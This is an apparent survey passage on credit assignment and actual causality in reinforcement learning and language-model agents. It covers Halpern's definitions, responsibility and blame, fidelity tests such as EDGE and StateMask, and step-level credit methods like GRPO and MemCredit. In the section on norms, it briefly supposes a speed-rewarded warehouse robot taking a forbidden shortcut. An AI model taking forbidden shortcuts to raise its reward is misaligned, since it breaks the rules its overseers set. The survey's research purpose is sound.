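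Swapping one action at a time was the reference point for the earned win, but here it would identify none of the agent's actions as a cause of the reward, because either of two actions would have been enough. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either would have started the fire. Under the earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl, each is a cause. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is only part of it. An advantage of the 2015 definition is that it distinguishes this case from a fire that needed both, where each is a cause by itself.

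Whether the first message deserves more credit than the second depends on a fact that can't be read from the reward: how the recipient handles messages. If the recipient acts on the first message and ignores any later one, the first message is like Suzy's rock. When we hold fixed that the recipient didn't act on the second message and remove the first, the recipient never acts, so the first message is the cause. If the recipient instead checks the inbox only at the end and needs to find at least one message, the two contribute equally. The advantages are 0.25 and 0 in both cases. The first message gets the larger advantage because it made the agent's success certain, which happens to match the messages' causal roles only in the first case.

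The advantages also depend on the agent's habits, unlike the degree of responsibility. If the agent always sends a message at its second chance, success is certain from the start, and both advantages are 0. Each of the two messages in the recorded episode still has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

### Actual causes in a sequence of decisions

The calculation for the two messages kept one action fixed while removing the other. But an agent that hadn't sent the first message might have behaved differently at its second chance. Triantafyllou and colleagues show why a definition of actual cause must account for such reactions.

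In the first example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first opportunity, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have poisoned the water at the second opportunity, so saving the victim requires preventing both poisonings. Under a but-for test that allows sets of actions, the cause of death is therefore the poisoning together with the assassin's later decision not to poison the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Halpern's 2015 definition avoids it by keeping the second action as it was, which makes the first poisoning the cause.

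Keeping actions fixed can also go wrong. In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Moving the antidote to the wine while keeping the poison there would save the victim, so Halpern's definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause of death. But the assassin would have seen the antidote in the wine and poisoned the water, so the bodyguard couldn't have changed the outcome.

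Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore include each agent's information state, which is everything the agent bases its decision on, such as its observations and memory. On their definition, a set of actions A is an actual cause of an outcome, under a contingency W (a set of other actions that one also changes), if the following conditions hold:

1. The actions in A and the outcome happened.
2. Changing the actions in A, and setting those in W to certain values, would have prevented the outcome.
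3. No smaller combination of the two sets would have done so.
4. For every action in A, the agent would have had the same information in the changed episode as in the real one.
5. For every action in W, the agent would have had different information.

In the water example, the assassin's first action belongs to A. The second belongs to W, because the assassin would have found clean water instead of poisoned. In the antidote example, the only cause is the assassin choosing the wine, since changing that choice is enough to save the victim.

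Under the definition, responsibility for the two messages depends on what the senders could observe, even if the messages and the reward stay the same. Suppose two agents send them, and the second would have sent its message whether or not the first did. If neither can see what the other does, the two actions together are the cause, and each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the second agent can see whether the first message was sent, removing that message changes the second agent's information. The second agent's action then belongs to the contingency, so the first agent still has a degree of 1/2 and the second has 0.

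An agent's degree in this calculation is the number of its actions in A divided by the total number of actions in A and W. If several causes involve the agent, its highest fraction is used. Oddly, this adaptation of Chockler and Halpern's formula gives a degree of 1/2 to an assassin who would have tried again, but a degree of 1 to one who would have given up after the first attempt. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own actions in W out of the count, so both assassins get 1. Their version can also average over all the causes that involve an agent, so that the result reflects how many ways the agent could have changed the outcome.

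One test of the definitions used a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two pairs of players bid cards for prizes. The test covered 50 games for each hand size from four to eight cards, all selected because the agents' team had failed to win, and the aim was to find the actions that caused this. One five-card game, a 0–0 draw in which every player always matched the prize, had 19 combinations of causes, alternative actions and contingencies. As the formulas took more of these combinations into account, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to its partner.

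With six cards, the two agents made 12 decisions per game. In at least half of the games, two or more of these decisions counted as parts of causes under Halpern's definition, and three or more under the but-for definition, although the agent would have had different information in the changed episode. Correcting violations of both the information and minimality conditions changed the agents' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change in any game was 50 to 112 percent, depending on the formula. These corrections follow Triantafyllou and colleagues' own standard. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of definition matters in ordinary play, but it didn't test whether people would agree with the definitions' results.

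The experiment also assumed a particular causal model, known policies and known chance events, and it relied on exhaustive search. Halpern proves that even checking whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all large models is unlikely. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) presents the first algorithm that lists every actual cause, and nothing else, in any causal model without feedback loops. For sequences of decisions, *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) replaces exhaustive search with a tree search that concentrates on promising changes. In three card games, this tree search nearly always came closer to the exact degrees of responsibility than simpler searches did.

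Faster search doesn't help if the record doesn't determine which chance events occurred. In that case, Triantafyllou and Radanovic sample chance events that fit the record and average the resulting degrees. They found that this average can be far from the true answer even with unlimited computing time. Lally and colleagues look for changes that would help under every causal model that fits. They call these changes only an analogue of actual causes, because an actual cause depends on the one set of chance events that occurred. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a probabilistic definition instead and finds causes of safety violations in the Lunar Lander benchmark and an F-16 autopilot simulator. It leaves the extension to Markov decision processes, where an agent chooses among actions, to future work.

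### From responsibility to blame

A correct degree of responsibility doesn't determine how much an agent is to blame, because blame also depends on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

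Suppose the two messages had each leaked the same password, and one sender believed there was an even chance that the other would leak it too. That sender's degree of blame would be 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, although the actual degree of responsibility was 1/2. Blame can also depend on what an agent should have known. A doctor who prescribes a fatal drug without knowing about its side effects has no blame relative to what the doctor believed. But a court may decide that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high relative to what the doctor would then have known.

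An advantage and a degree of blame both average over what might have happened. But the advantage's average is based on the critic's learned predictions, which may not reflect the information the agent had or should have had.

Judging an action also requires knowing what else the agent could have done. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definitions. They write that Truman was undoubtedly partly responsible for the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that a moral judgment must also consider his other options and their likely results. An advantage compares an action with the policy's average rather than with the best option, so an action with an advantage of 0 can still be an avoidable mistake.

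Norms can also affect what counts as a cause. Halpern describes two companies that pollute a river, one with 100 kilograms and the other with 60. If 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish, his 2015 definition makes only the first company a cause of their death. Under the law, the second would typically count as a contributor too. Credit can reflect a norm only if breaking the norm affects the reward. If a warehouse robot is rewarded only for speed, a forbidden shortcut may well have the highest credit in the episode.

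*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated crash in which the cause is clear but the reason for the car's decision isn't. A self-driving car without the right of way enters an intersection because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car drives straight on, and they collide. The self-driving car might be a reasonable driver that trusted the signal, a reckless one that ignored the risk, or one that looks for opportunities to crash, perhaps for insurance fraud. Waiting would have prevented the collision in all three cases, so swapping that single action can't distinguish between them.

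Judson and colleagues separate the three cars by analysing each car's program and asking how it would have acted in other situations. A different turn signal could have made the reasonable car wait, but not the other two. Only the car that looks for crashes would have waited to lure the other car into its path if it had arrived first and the other car hadn't been signalling. These answers are about situations that never arose, so they can't appear in any list of credits for the steps that led to the crash.

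## Testing credit signals by changing the steps they point to

When a simulator can rerun an episode, researchers can directly check whether a highlighted step mattered by going back to it, making the agent do something else, and seeing how the result changes. This takes much less computation than calculating degrees of responsibility. Researchers have mostly used it to test methods for explaining agents, but their comparisons include RUDDER and measures based on action values, so they also provide some evidence about training signals.

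### The basic test

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, introduced a version of the test that later work adopted:

1. An explanation method ranks the steps of a recorded episode, and the test takes the top K.
2. Among these, it finds the longest run of consecutive steps.
3. A simulator replays the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
4. The agent takes random actions until the run ends.
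5. The agent's own policy finishes the game.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, write the resulting fidelity score so that higher is better:

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / T)

Here d is the change in return, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the run and T is the length of the episode. Suppose a run of 10 steps in a 200-step episode changes the return by half the largest possible change. The score is log 10, or about 2.3. A run of two steps would get the same score if it changed the return by a tenth of the largest possible change.

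The test covers only the longest run of highlighted steps. In the earned win, if a method correctly highlighted the key and the door, the test would cover only one of them, because the glance lies in between. Guo and colleagues suggest testing several runs as a future improvement.

The change in return also needs a baseline, because a game can turn out differently even without interference. Applying the test to single steps of the earned win gives these average drops.

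| Step changed | Agent that chooses everything at random | Agent that always takes the key and opens door A |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Glance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Door | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the random agent, the glance appears to matter as much as the door. The agent chooses its door afresh after the change, so it loses half of the replays whichever step the test alters. Altering randomly chosen steps would expose the problem, because the drop would be the same as for highlighted ones. A closer control would replay the episode to the same point and let the agent continue without interference. The main comparisons in *EDGE* and *StateMask* are between explanation methods, so they show which method picks the more sensitive steps, but not how much better it is than picking steps at random.

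### EDGE and the number of steps

EDGE predicts an episode's final reward, as RUDDER does, but its last stage is simple enough to interpret. A recurrent network first summarizes each step and the whole episode. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then turns each step into a number, accounting for similarities between steps and between episodes. The prediction is a weighted sum of these numbers, and EDGE uses the weights as its explanation.

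Guo and colleagues mainly tested a version that gives each step number a fixed weight, so the 40th step of every Pong episode has the same weight, whatever happened in it. This can work because one agent's games tend to start and develop in similar ways, but the weights describe when the agent's actions usually matter, not what decided a particular game. Guo and colleagues also built a version whose weights vary between episodes, but its fidelity was slightly worse.

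The tests used trained agents in Pong and in two contests between simulated robots: You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a runner tries to get past a blocker, and Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shootout. In all three games, EDGE had higher fidelity than RUDDER, gradient-based methods and two kinds of attention-like network for every K tested.

A second experiment measured the effect as a change in the agent's win rate. Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 winning episodes, found the step numbers each method most often ranked highly, and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. The supplement to *EDGE* repeats this with different numbers of steps. The changes below are in percentage points.

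| Game | Steps changed | RUDDER | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10 | −4.3 | −61.9 |
| Pong | 30 | −19.9 | −65.5 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 10 | −9.7 | −9.6 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 30 | −32.5 | −35.1 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 10 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Kick-And-Defend | 30 | −21.8 | −43.5 |

With 10 steps, EDGE was clearly better than RUDDER only in Pong. With 30, it was also clearly better in Kick-And-Defend, a penalty shootout, so the conclusion about that game depended on the number of steps tested. The design may also have put RUDDER at a disadvantage, because it reduced the credits for individual episodes to one list of step numbers for all episodes.

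A much simpler rule came close to EDGE in Pong. It picks the steps with the largest gap between the policy's most and least likely actions. Changing 10 of those steps lowered the win rate by 50.3 points, and changing 30 lowered it by 62.3.

Tests in the environment can disagree with tests of the prediction model. Saulières's survey groups EDGE with the method in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (Liu and colleagues, 2023), which looks for the video frames that are enough to predict the return. Hiding the other frames shows what the predictor needs, but it doesn't change anything the agent did. Guo and colleagues measured both fit to the prediction model and fidelity in the game, and found cases where an explanation had a good fit but low fidelity.

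### Replacement actions and later reactions

A random replacement can repeat the recorded action, which is why the trained agent's drops in the key-and-door game are 0.25 and 0.5. Cheng and colleagues exclude the agent's own action from the replacements when they train StateMask. With that rule, the same agent's drops would be 0.5, 0 and 1, as in the single-swap answer.

*Apprentice* (2026), which trains agents to play visual games by imitating a programmed expert, uses the worst action instead. Starting at a given step, it forces the opposite of the expert's choice for n steps in a row and then lets the expert take over. The step's slack is the largest n after which the expert can still save the episode, and a step with little slack is critical. Slack measures how many mistakes the situation allows when a skilled player takes over afterwards, so a step with plenty of slack under the expert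 could have none under the original agent.

How the test handles later actions matters just as much, as in the example of the assassin who could try again. If the agent chooses its later actions again after the change, the test shows how one forced mistake affects an agent that can react. Repeating the recorded actions instead shows whether the changed step was necessary given everything else the agent did.

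Repeating actions can also produce behaviour that no agent would show, so Guo and colleagues let the policy finish the game. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) uses only recorded runs to estimate the effect of removing parts of an agent, and acknowledges that a mistake could have made the later actions differ from those recorded.

### StateMask and its successors

StateMask learns which of an agent's actions can be replaced without much effect on its return. A second network, the mask, observes each state and either keeps the agent's action or replaces it with a random one. Training rewards the mask for replacing actions often but keeps the agent's average return as close as possible to its original level. A state is important if the mask usually keeps the agent's action there.

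For the agent that always takes the key and opens door A, the mask can interfere with the glance without reducing how often the agent wins, but not with the key or the door. For an agent that chooses at random, the mask can interfere with every step, because the agent still wins half the time when one random door is replaced with the other. No step in the earned win would then count as important, even though opening door B would have lost it.

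Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on ten tasks, with 500 episodes each. The masked agent's average return differed from the original agent's by about 5 percent on average and 15 percent at most, and StateMask had the highest fidelity in every game. They also used each method to select 10 percent of the steps, then forced random actions at those steps. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points. LazyMDP ranks states by the best action's value minus the average action value.

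| Game | Highest state value | LazyMDP | EDGE | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.4 | −36.2 | −63.0 | −84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −14.8 | −28.9 | −2.6 | −35.9 |
| Connect Four | −26.3 | −22.6 | −33.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −18.6 | −25.2 | −0.3 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −77.3 | −72.0 | −70.0 | −83.0 |

StateMask had an advantage here because it learned from the effects of random actions, which are also what the test measures. The results are good evidence that it finds the steps where a random action does harm, but weaker evidence that it would find the steps where a different strategy would have won.

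EDGE's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass depends heavily on the set-up. Guo and colleagues measured a drop of 29.3 points from changing 20 steps in episodes of at most 200, while Cheng and colleagues measured a drop of 2.6 points from changing 10 percent of the steps. The difference could come from the agents, the exact number of steps changed or how each study chose them.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask can miss helpful and harmful steps that cancel each other out. Redundant steps cause a related problem. If an agent always sends two messages when one would do, the mask can block either message without changing the result, but not both. Only one of them then looks important, and which one depends on chance in training.

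Several later methods build on this work. *RICE* (2024) simplifies the training of the mask and restarts the agent from critical states to improve it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reuses EDGE's model in a defence against hidden triggers in an agent's policy. *MAGIC-MASK* (2025) extends masking to teams of agents. It treats a large drop in reward after random changes as a sign that the changed steps were critical, but it also lists smaller drops as one of its strengths because it takes them as a sign of robustness. Both readings can make sense, but they need separate tests. Comparing explanations requires keeping the agent the same, because a more robust agent will lose less from a mistake at any step.

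F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole trajectories. Their score for each step multiplies its state importance I(s), the gap between the best and worst action values, by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal:

score = I(s) × |V(s) / V(final state)|

A trajectory's score is the average score of its steps. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five top-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. When trajectories were ranked by the action-value gap alone, the top five had an average reward of 117 and ran to the 1,000-step limit.

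F and colleagues then took the best trajectory identified by each measure. At every state along each trajectory, they forbade the recorded action and let the agent continue with its policy. Every alternative was worse than the trajectory chosen with the new measure, while some were better than the one chosen with the gap alone.

This shows that the new measure found a better run, but not that its high-scoring steps mattered more than the others. Showing that would require comparing the losses at high-scoring and low-scoring steps. The method also picks the top-ranked run with the best outcome. If chance affects outcomes, an exceptionally good run will usually beat its replays even when nothing is forbidden, so this test also needs unrestricted replays as a control.

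### History explanations

Saulières, Cooper and Dupin de Saint-Cyr (2023), in *Predicate-based explanation of Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the effect of changing an action rather than estimating it from samples. They introduced a score equal to the probability of a chosen event, such as falling into a hole, after the agent's action, minus the average probability after the alternatives. Saulières and colleagues later used this score in their backward method.

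An exact calculation has to follow every way the environment could respond. With three possible results per move, five further moves give up to 243 scenarios, and 20 give about 3.5 billion. Saulières and colleagues prove that the problem is #W[1]-hard in the number of steps. Under standard assumptions, this means that no algorithm can limit the steep growth in running time to the number of steps and take only modestly longer in larger environments.

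Their approximation follows all possible responses at first, but only the most likely one in each of the last n steps. They tested it on 1,000 five-step histories for each event. Fixing the last four transitions this way cut the average time from 27.9 seconds to 0.8 for a drone task, and from 21.5 seconds to 0.3 for Connect Four.

The similarity between exact and approximate scores averaged at least 0.918, but this measure is lenient. In the paper's worked example, an approximation that gave every action a score of zero would still have a similarity of 0.86. More usefully, the exact and approximate scores ranked the same action as most important in 76 to 88 percent of histories, depending on the task.

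The worked example comes from Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent slips sideways 40 percent of the time. The agent falls into a hole after five moves. The moves' exact scores for falling in are −0.323, 0.315, −0.262, −0.294 and −0.119, so the second move counts as the most important. That move carried a risk of at least 60 percent of falling into a nearby hole, but the agent survived it and made three more moves. It fell after the last one, which was less risky than the average alternative.

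The second move may have contributed by leaving the agent in a bad position, but the score doesn't establish this. It measures how dangerous the move was on average, without using the record of where the agent slipped.

### Contrastive Retrospection and tasks with known causes

In some tasks, the researchers know which steps are necessary because they wrote the rules. *Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used such tasks to check a method that compares successful episodes with failed ones. The method learns up to 20 prototypes, patterns that a state can match more or less closely. Training pushes each prototype's best match towards 1 in every success and towards 0 in every failure, and encourages different prototypes to match different moments. The agent then gets an extra reward whenever it reaches a matching state.

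In one task, the agent had to collect every key to succeed, and there were up to four. Sun and colleagues looked up the states that best matched each prototype and found that each prototype corresponded to a different key. In another task, the agent had to pick up a flat object in one room and later stand on it to reach an orange. One prototype consistently matched the moment when the agent picked up a flat object, whether it was a box or a table and whatever its colour. This held even for black objects, which the agent had never seen in training.

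This is direct evidence about the highlighted steps, because the rules make those steps necessary. The same experiments give indirect evidence about RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and Temporal Value Transport. These methods learned the task with one key, but their performance collapsed as Sun and colleagues added more keys.

The tasks suited the method, however, because every success required the same few steps. In the key-and-door game, an agent can also win without the key. If it chooses at random, taking the key is equally common in wins and losses, so comparing them can't identify that step. If winning leaves a visible sign, such as an open door, a prototype could match the sign perfectly, even though the sign is a result of winning and not a cause.

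### Studies with people

Guo and colleagues asked 30 people to compare EDGE with a method that highlights the parts of the screen behind each action. Participants first had to tell a well-trained agent from one that had adapted too closely to a single opponent. Eleven of the 15 who saw EDGE's explanations got it right, as did 10 of the 15 who saw the other kind, so EDGE showed no clear benefit. All 30 then saw both kinds, and 21 chose EDGE as the one that better helped them understand why an agent had won or lost. The reported p-value of 0.008 leaves out the probability of exactly 21 people choosing EDGE. Including it gives 0.021, which still favours EDGE.

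Cheng and colleagues showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend with the critical steps marked by four methods, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. For a nearly optimal agent, 71 percent chose StateMask, and for a weaker one, 59 percent did. People probably expect the kick to matter in a penalty shootout before they see any explanation, so they may well prefer one that marks it. Neither study asked participants to find a cause the researchers had planted. A better study would give an agent a hidden fault and count how many people found the faulty step using each method.

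### Tests of the training signals

Tasks with known causes can show whether credit goes to the right step, but they are usually small, and their designers choose which difficulties to include. Changing an agent's actions works in larger games, but the result depends on which actions are substituted and how the agent reacts. Studies with people can show whether an explanation is useful or convincing, but a convincing explanation can be wrong. The credit signals used in training have passed few of these tests.

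| Signal | Tasks with known causes | Changed actions | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility traces | Slow learning in Trace-Back | No known test | No known test |
| Advantages | Accurate estimates on a chain with known values | Only related measures, with mixed results | Only related measures |
| RUDDER | Fast learning in Trace-Back, failure with several keys | Behind EDGE in Pong, about level in You-Shall-Not-Pass | No known test |
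| Hindsight credit | Correct links for COCOA, false links for the state-conditioned version | No known test | No known test |

Gaps between action values are related to advantages. LazyMDP's gap equals the advantage of the best action if the action values are averaged over the agent's policy. In the table from *StateMask*, this gap found sensitive steps in all five games, but less well than StateMask did in each. This result is only weak evidence about the advantage of the action the agent took, which can be zero or negative when the gap is large.

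COCOA has the strongest evidence from tasks with known causes, because Meulemans and colleagues compared its weights directly with the rules of the task. SkillLuck offers a similar check for Shapley credit. For RUDDER and eligibility traces, the evidence from such tasks is mostly how fast agents learned.

Most of the missing comparisons would be easy to run. In an episode with a single reward at the end, an eligibility trace ranks steps by recency alone, so a researcher could test it by adding "the last K steps" to the methods being compared. The same addition would be a useful check on EDGE, whose main version also ranks steps only by when they occur.

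## Step-level credit in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes text, which may include a web search or a line of code, and the environment returns the result. The reward usually comes once, when a checker decides whether the agent completed the task. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical agent's episode at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When such an agent fails, its developers want to know which turn to look at first, but they can't learn this from the credits that a widely used training method assigns.

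### One number for the whole episode

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task G times, and attempt i gets the credit

credit = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

GRPO is popular partly because it needs no critic. Many versions divide the credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which only changes its scale. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a decisive choice of tool gets as much as the formatting of the answer.

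If all the attempts succeed or all fail, every credit is zero. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in 59 to 64 percent of groups in early training runs on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. Crude credit can also distort what an agent learns. The survey describes an "echo trap", in which agents given a single reward per episode settle into safe, repetitive behaviour.

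Researchers have responded with many finer-grained credit signals. The survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, 56 of which propose a way to assign credit. Of those 56, 31 deal at least partly with agents, 21 with reasoning in a single response, and 4 with teams of agents.

### Values from restarts and shared states

VinePPO (Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of a position by restarting from it. It takes the text hₜ written up to step t, has the model finish it K times, and averages the rewards:

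V(hₜ) ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_K) / K

The survey gives the credit as R − V(hₜ), where R is the reward of the recorded attempt. This still credits a step with everything that happened after it. The difference between successive estimates, V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ), includes only the change in the estimate during the step.

GiGPO (Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra restarts. It looks for states that several attempts at the same task passed through and compares the results that followed:

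shared-state credit = γᵀ⁻ᵗR − average of γᵀ⁻ᵗR over all visits to that state

Here T is the number of steps in the attempt. GiGPO adds this to a credit for the whole episode like GRPO's.

Suppose an agent in the key-and-door game takes the key half the time and always opens door A. In a group of four attempts, it wins both attempts with the key and one of the two without it. Without discounting, and with exact values for the restarts, the credits for the three steps are as follows.

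| Signal | Earned win: key, glance, door A | Lucky win: no key, glance, door A |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Shared-state credit | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Change in restart value | 0.25, 0, 0 | −0.25, 0, 0.5 |

Shared-state credit works better than GRPO on the earned win, but in the lucky win it gives the useless glance 0.5 because the later coin flip went the agent's way. Only the change in restart value marks leaving the key as a poor choice, though it still credits opening door A for the result of the coin flip. In the earned win, none of the finer signals credits opening door A, because this agent always opens it.

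Restart values are also noisy. With nine restarts per position and an even chance of success, each estimate is typically off by about 0.17, and the difference between two estimates is typically off by about 0.24. Reducing the error in the difference to 0.05 takes 200 restarts at every position.

### Process reward models and hindsight critics

A trained process reward model can score steps without restarting from each one. Math-Shepherd, an early example for mathematics, samples several continuations from every step of a solution and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. A network trained on these labels can then score the steps of new solutions.

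How an algorithm combines the scores matters. If it adds them up, a model can hide a bad step among many good ones. PURE (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the lowest score still to come:

V(sₜ) = E[min(rₜ, rₜ₊₁, …, r_T)]

If three steps score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the sum from the first step is 1.9 and the minimum is 0.1. The minimum suits a mathematical proof, where one wrong step ruins the result, but it is less suitable for an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes.

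Restarting an agent from every turn means running tools and websites again, so AgentPRM trains its scorer with temporal-difference learning instead, and reports needing about an eighth as many samples. SWEET-RL gives the critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer. This makes turns easier to judge, but the critic may mark down a turn that was sensible given what the agent knew.

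Other methods look back from the result. HCAPO shows a finished episode to a language model, which generates alternatives for each turn. C3 replaces a turn with a default and calculates

credit = R − R̂(episode without turn t)

where R̂ is usually a language model's estimate of what would have happened, because the method doesn't run the changed episode in the environment. In *InT* (2026), a model proposes changes to its own reasoning, and the method checks whether they change the answer. More than 60 percent of the first errors in its failed attempts came after the 50th step, so developers can't find most of them by reading only the beginning.

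### Why agents are harder than reasoning

Restarting a chain of reasoning is fairly easy, because the text contains most of what the model needs to continue. But feeding the text back in doesn't restore the model's exact internal state, so the survey recommends repeating identical restarts to measure the resulting noise. For an agent, the environment also has to return to its earlier state. A web page may have changed since the agent read it, and restarting doesn't undo actions such as sending an email.

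Agents also see only part of their environment, so a call to the wrong database may have been the best choice given the results the agent had seen. According to the survey, most credit methods don't distinguish among bad decisions, missing information, and sensible exploration that happened to find nothing.

An agent may take many kinds of steps in one episode, such as planning, choosing a tool, writing a query, messaging a user and tidying up a file. Removing a message and replacing a search query are different interventions, so their credits aren't directly comparable. Of the 42 papers examined in full for the survey, 20 address this mixture of actions, 19 address limited replay and only 10 address partial observation.

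The survey also proves a result about replaying a step from its full prior state, once with the recorded action and once with a chosen alternative, using the same rules for everything that follows. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect compared with that alternative, under those rules.

The second result is that a text log may not show even whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses a search tool when a hidden coin lands heads and a database when it lands tails, and it always succeeds. In one world, the search tool always works, but the database would have failed on heads. In another, the database always works, but the search tool would have failed on tails. Choosing the search tool raises the average chance of success by 0.5 in the first world and lowers it by 0.5 in the second, but both worlds produce the same logs. A language model that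 reads such a log and names the decisive tool must be relying on prior assumptions about the tools.

### Removing an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, assign credit to whole agents in a team. Their method, CCPO, gives agent i

creditᵢ = R(team) − R(team without agent i)

In one set of experiments, a Thinker writes out some reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer a mathematics problem. The Solver also answers the problem without the Thinker, and the Thinker's credit depends on how the two answers compare. If both are right, the Thinker gets no credit, which discourages it from relying on the Solver to do the work. Without the Solver there would be no answer to compare, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with the result it gets alone.

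The comparison uses a fresh attempt by the Solver, so the two runs can differ by chance. Suppose the Solver is right half the time whether or not it reads the Thinker's notes. With rewards of 1 and 0, the Thinker then gets a credit of 1 in a quarter of the cases and −1 in another quarter, although its notes have no effect. These credits average zero, which is enough for training. The proof that CCPO leaves the average update unchanged uses the Solver's result without the notes as a baseline, so it doesn't guarantee that any single credit is right.

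With GRPO as the training algorithm, CCPO beat a shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, a test of 40 competition problems, one model rose from 20 to 35 percent while another fell from 57.5 to 45 percent. CCPO also needs extra runs, and the experiments didn't give the shared reward as much computation.

### Removing a memory or a tool result

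Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemCredit*, assign credit to single items in an agent's memory. Long histories don't fit into the model's input, so something has to choose which items the agent sees. The credit for showing memory m alongside a set S of other memories is

credit(m, S) = V(S with m) − V(S)

ALFWorld is deterministic and can return to an earlier state, so the researchers ran the agent twice from the same state, with and without the memory, and compared the rewards. This is much closer to a real counterfactual than a language model's guess about what would have happened.

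Of 1,041 such comparisons from 45 tasks, 86.9 percent showed no measurable change. The average credit was 0.176 after a failed action and 0.029 otherwise. A memory's credit had almost no correlation with how closely its content matched the current situation (−0.011).

As with the two messages, redundancy can produce a credit of zero. Guo, Zhang and colleagues point out that if two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one alone may have no effect. They address this by varying the set S. For example, showing a memory that records where the key is may turn a failure into a success if S is empty, but it changes nothing if S already contains a copy. Some of the 86.9 percent may be redundant memories, since the paper calculates its removal figures by taking one item away from the full set.

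The agent can't run these comparisons while it works, so a small model learns to predict the credits. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the measured credits, but they were good enough for choosing memories. With a memory limit of 500 tokens, the agent completed 86.6 percent of 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks. It completed 65.7 percent with a standard search formula that selects memories by shared words, and 82.8 percent with MemArbiter, the best competing method.

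Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used a rank correlation to check learned credit directly. In *TRACER*, they trained a policy that shortens the outputs of an agent's tools, using a learned model to credit each choice. To check the model, they returned to saved points in unseen episodes and reran the agent with and without one tool's output restored in full, repeating each pair of runs three times. The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, and the model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 84 percent of cases. It also identified 82 percent of the three most consequential tools, but sessions averaged only seven or eight tool calls, so a random choice would have found around 40 percent or more.

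This test shows that a training-time credit can approximate a measured effect. But the credit is assigned to decisions about shortening text, and the effect it predicts is mainly extra work, such as having to run a query again. It doesn't show which of the agent's own actions led to a wrong answer.

### Explanations as the training signal

People usually ask whether credit can serve as an explanation. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, reverse the direction and use explanations as credit. Their Explanatory World Model is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that reads a recorded episode. For each outcome, it names the earlier events that plausibly contributed and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. An algorithm then moves the reward to those events:

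share of event c = reward × w_c / (sum of the weights)

The algorithm ignores events with very low weights. If a named event has its own explanation, the algorithm can pass the reward further back in the same way, up to a chosen depth, without changing the total reward. In one example from Crafter, a survival game, the reward of 4 at the end of an episode first moves to collecting wood, making a sword and collecting stone. Placing a table and making a pickaxe receive credit only at the second level of explanation. The same explanation can therefore yield different credits, depending on the depth.

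In the earned win, a good explainer might give the key a weight of 0.5 and door A a weight of 1, equal to their single-swap drops. The algorithm would turn these weights into credits of 1/3 and 2/3. In the lucky win, the explainer could name no action, and the reward would stay at the end of the episode. If the explainer named no action because it attributed the win to luck, it would explain the coin flip better than most credit methods do.

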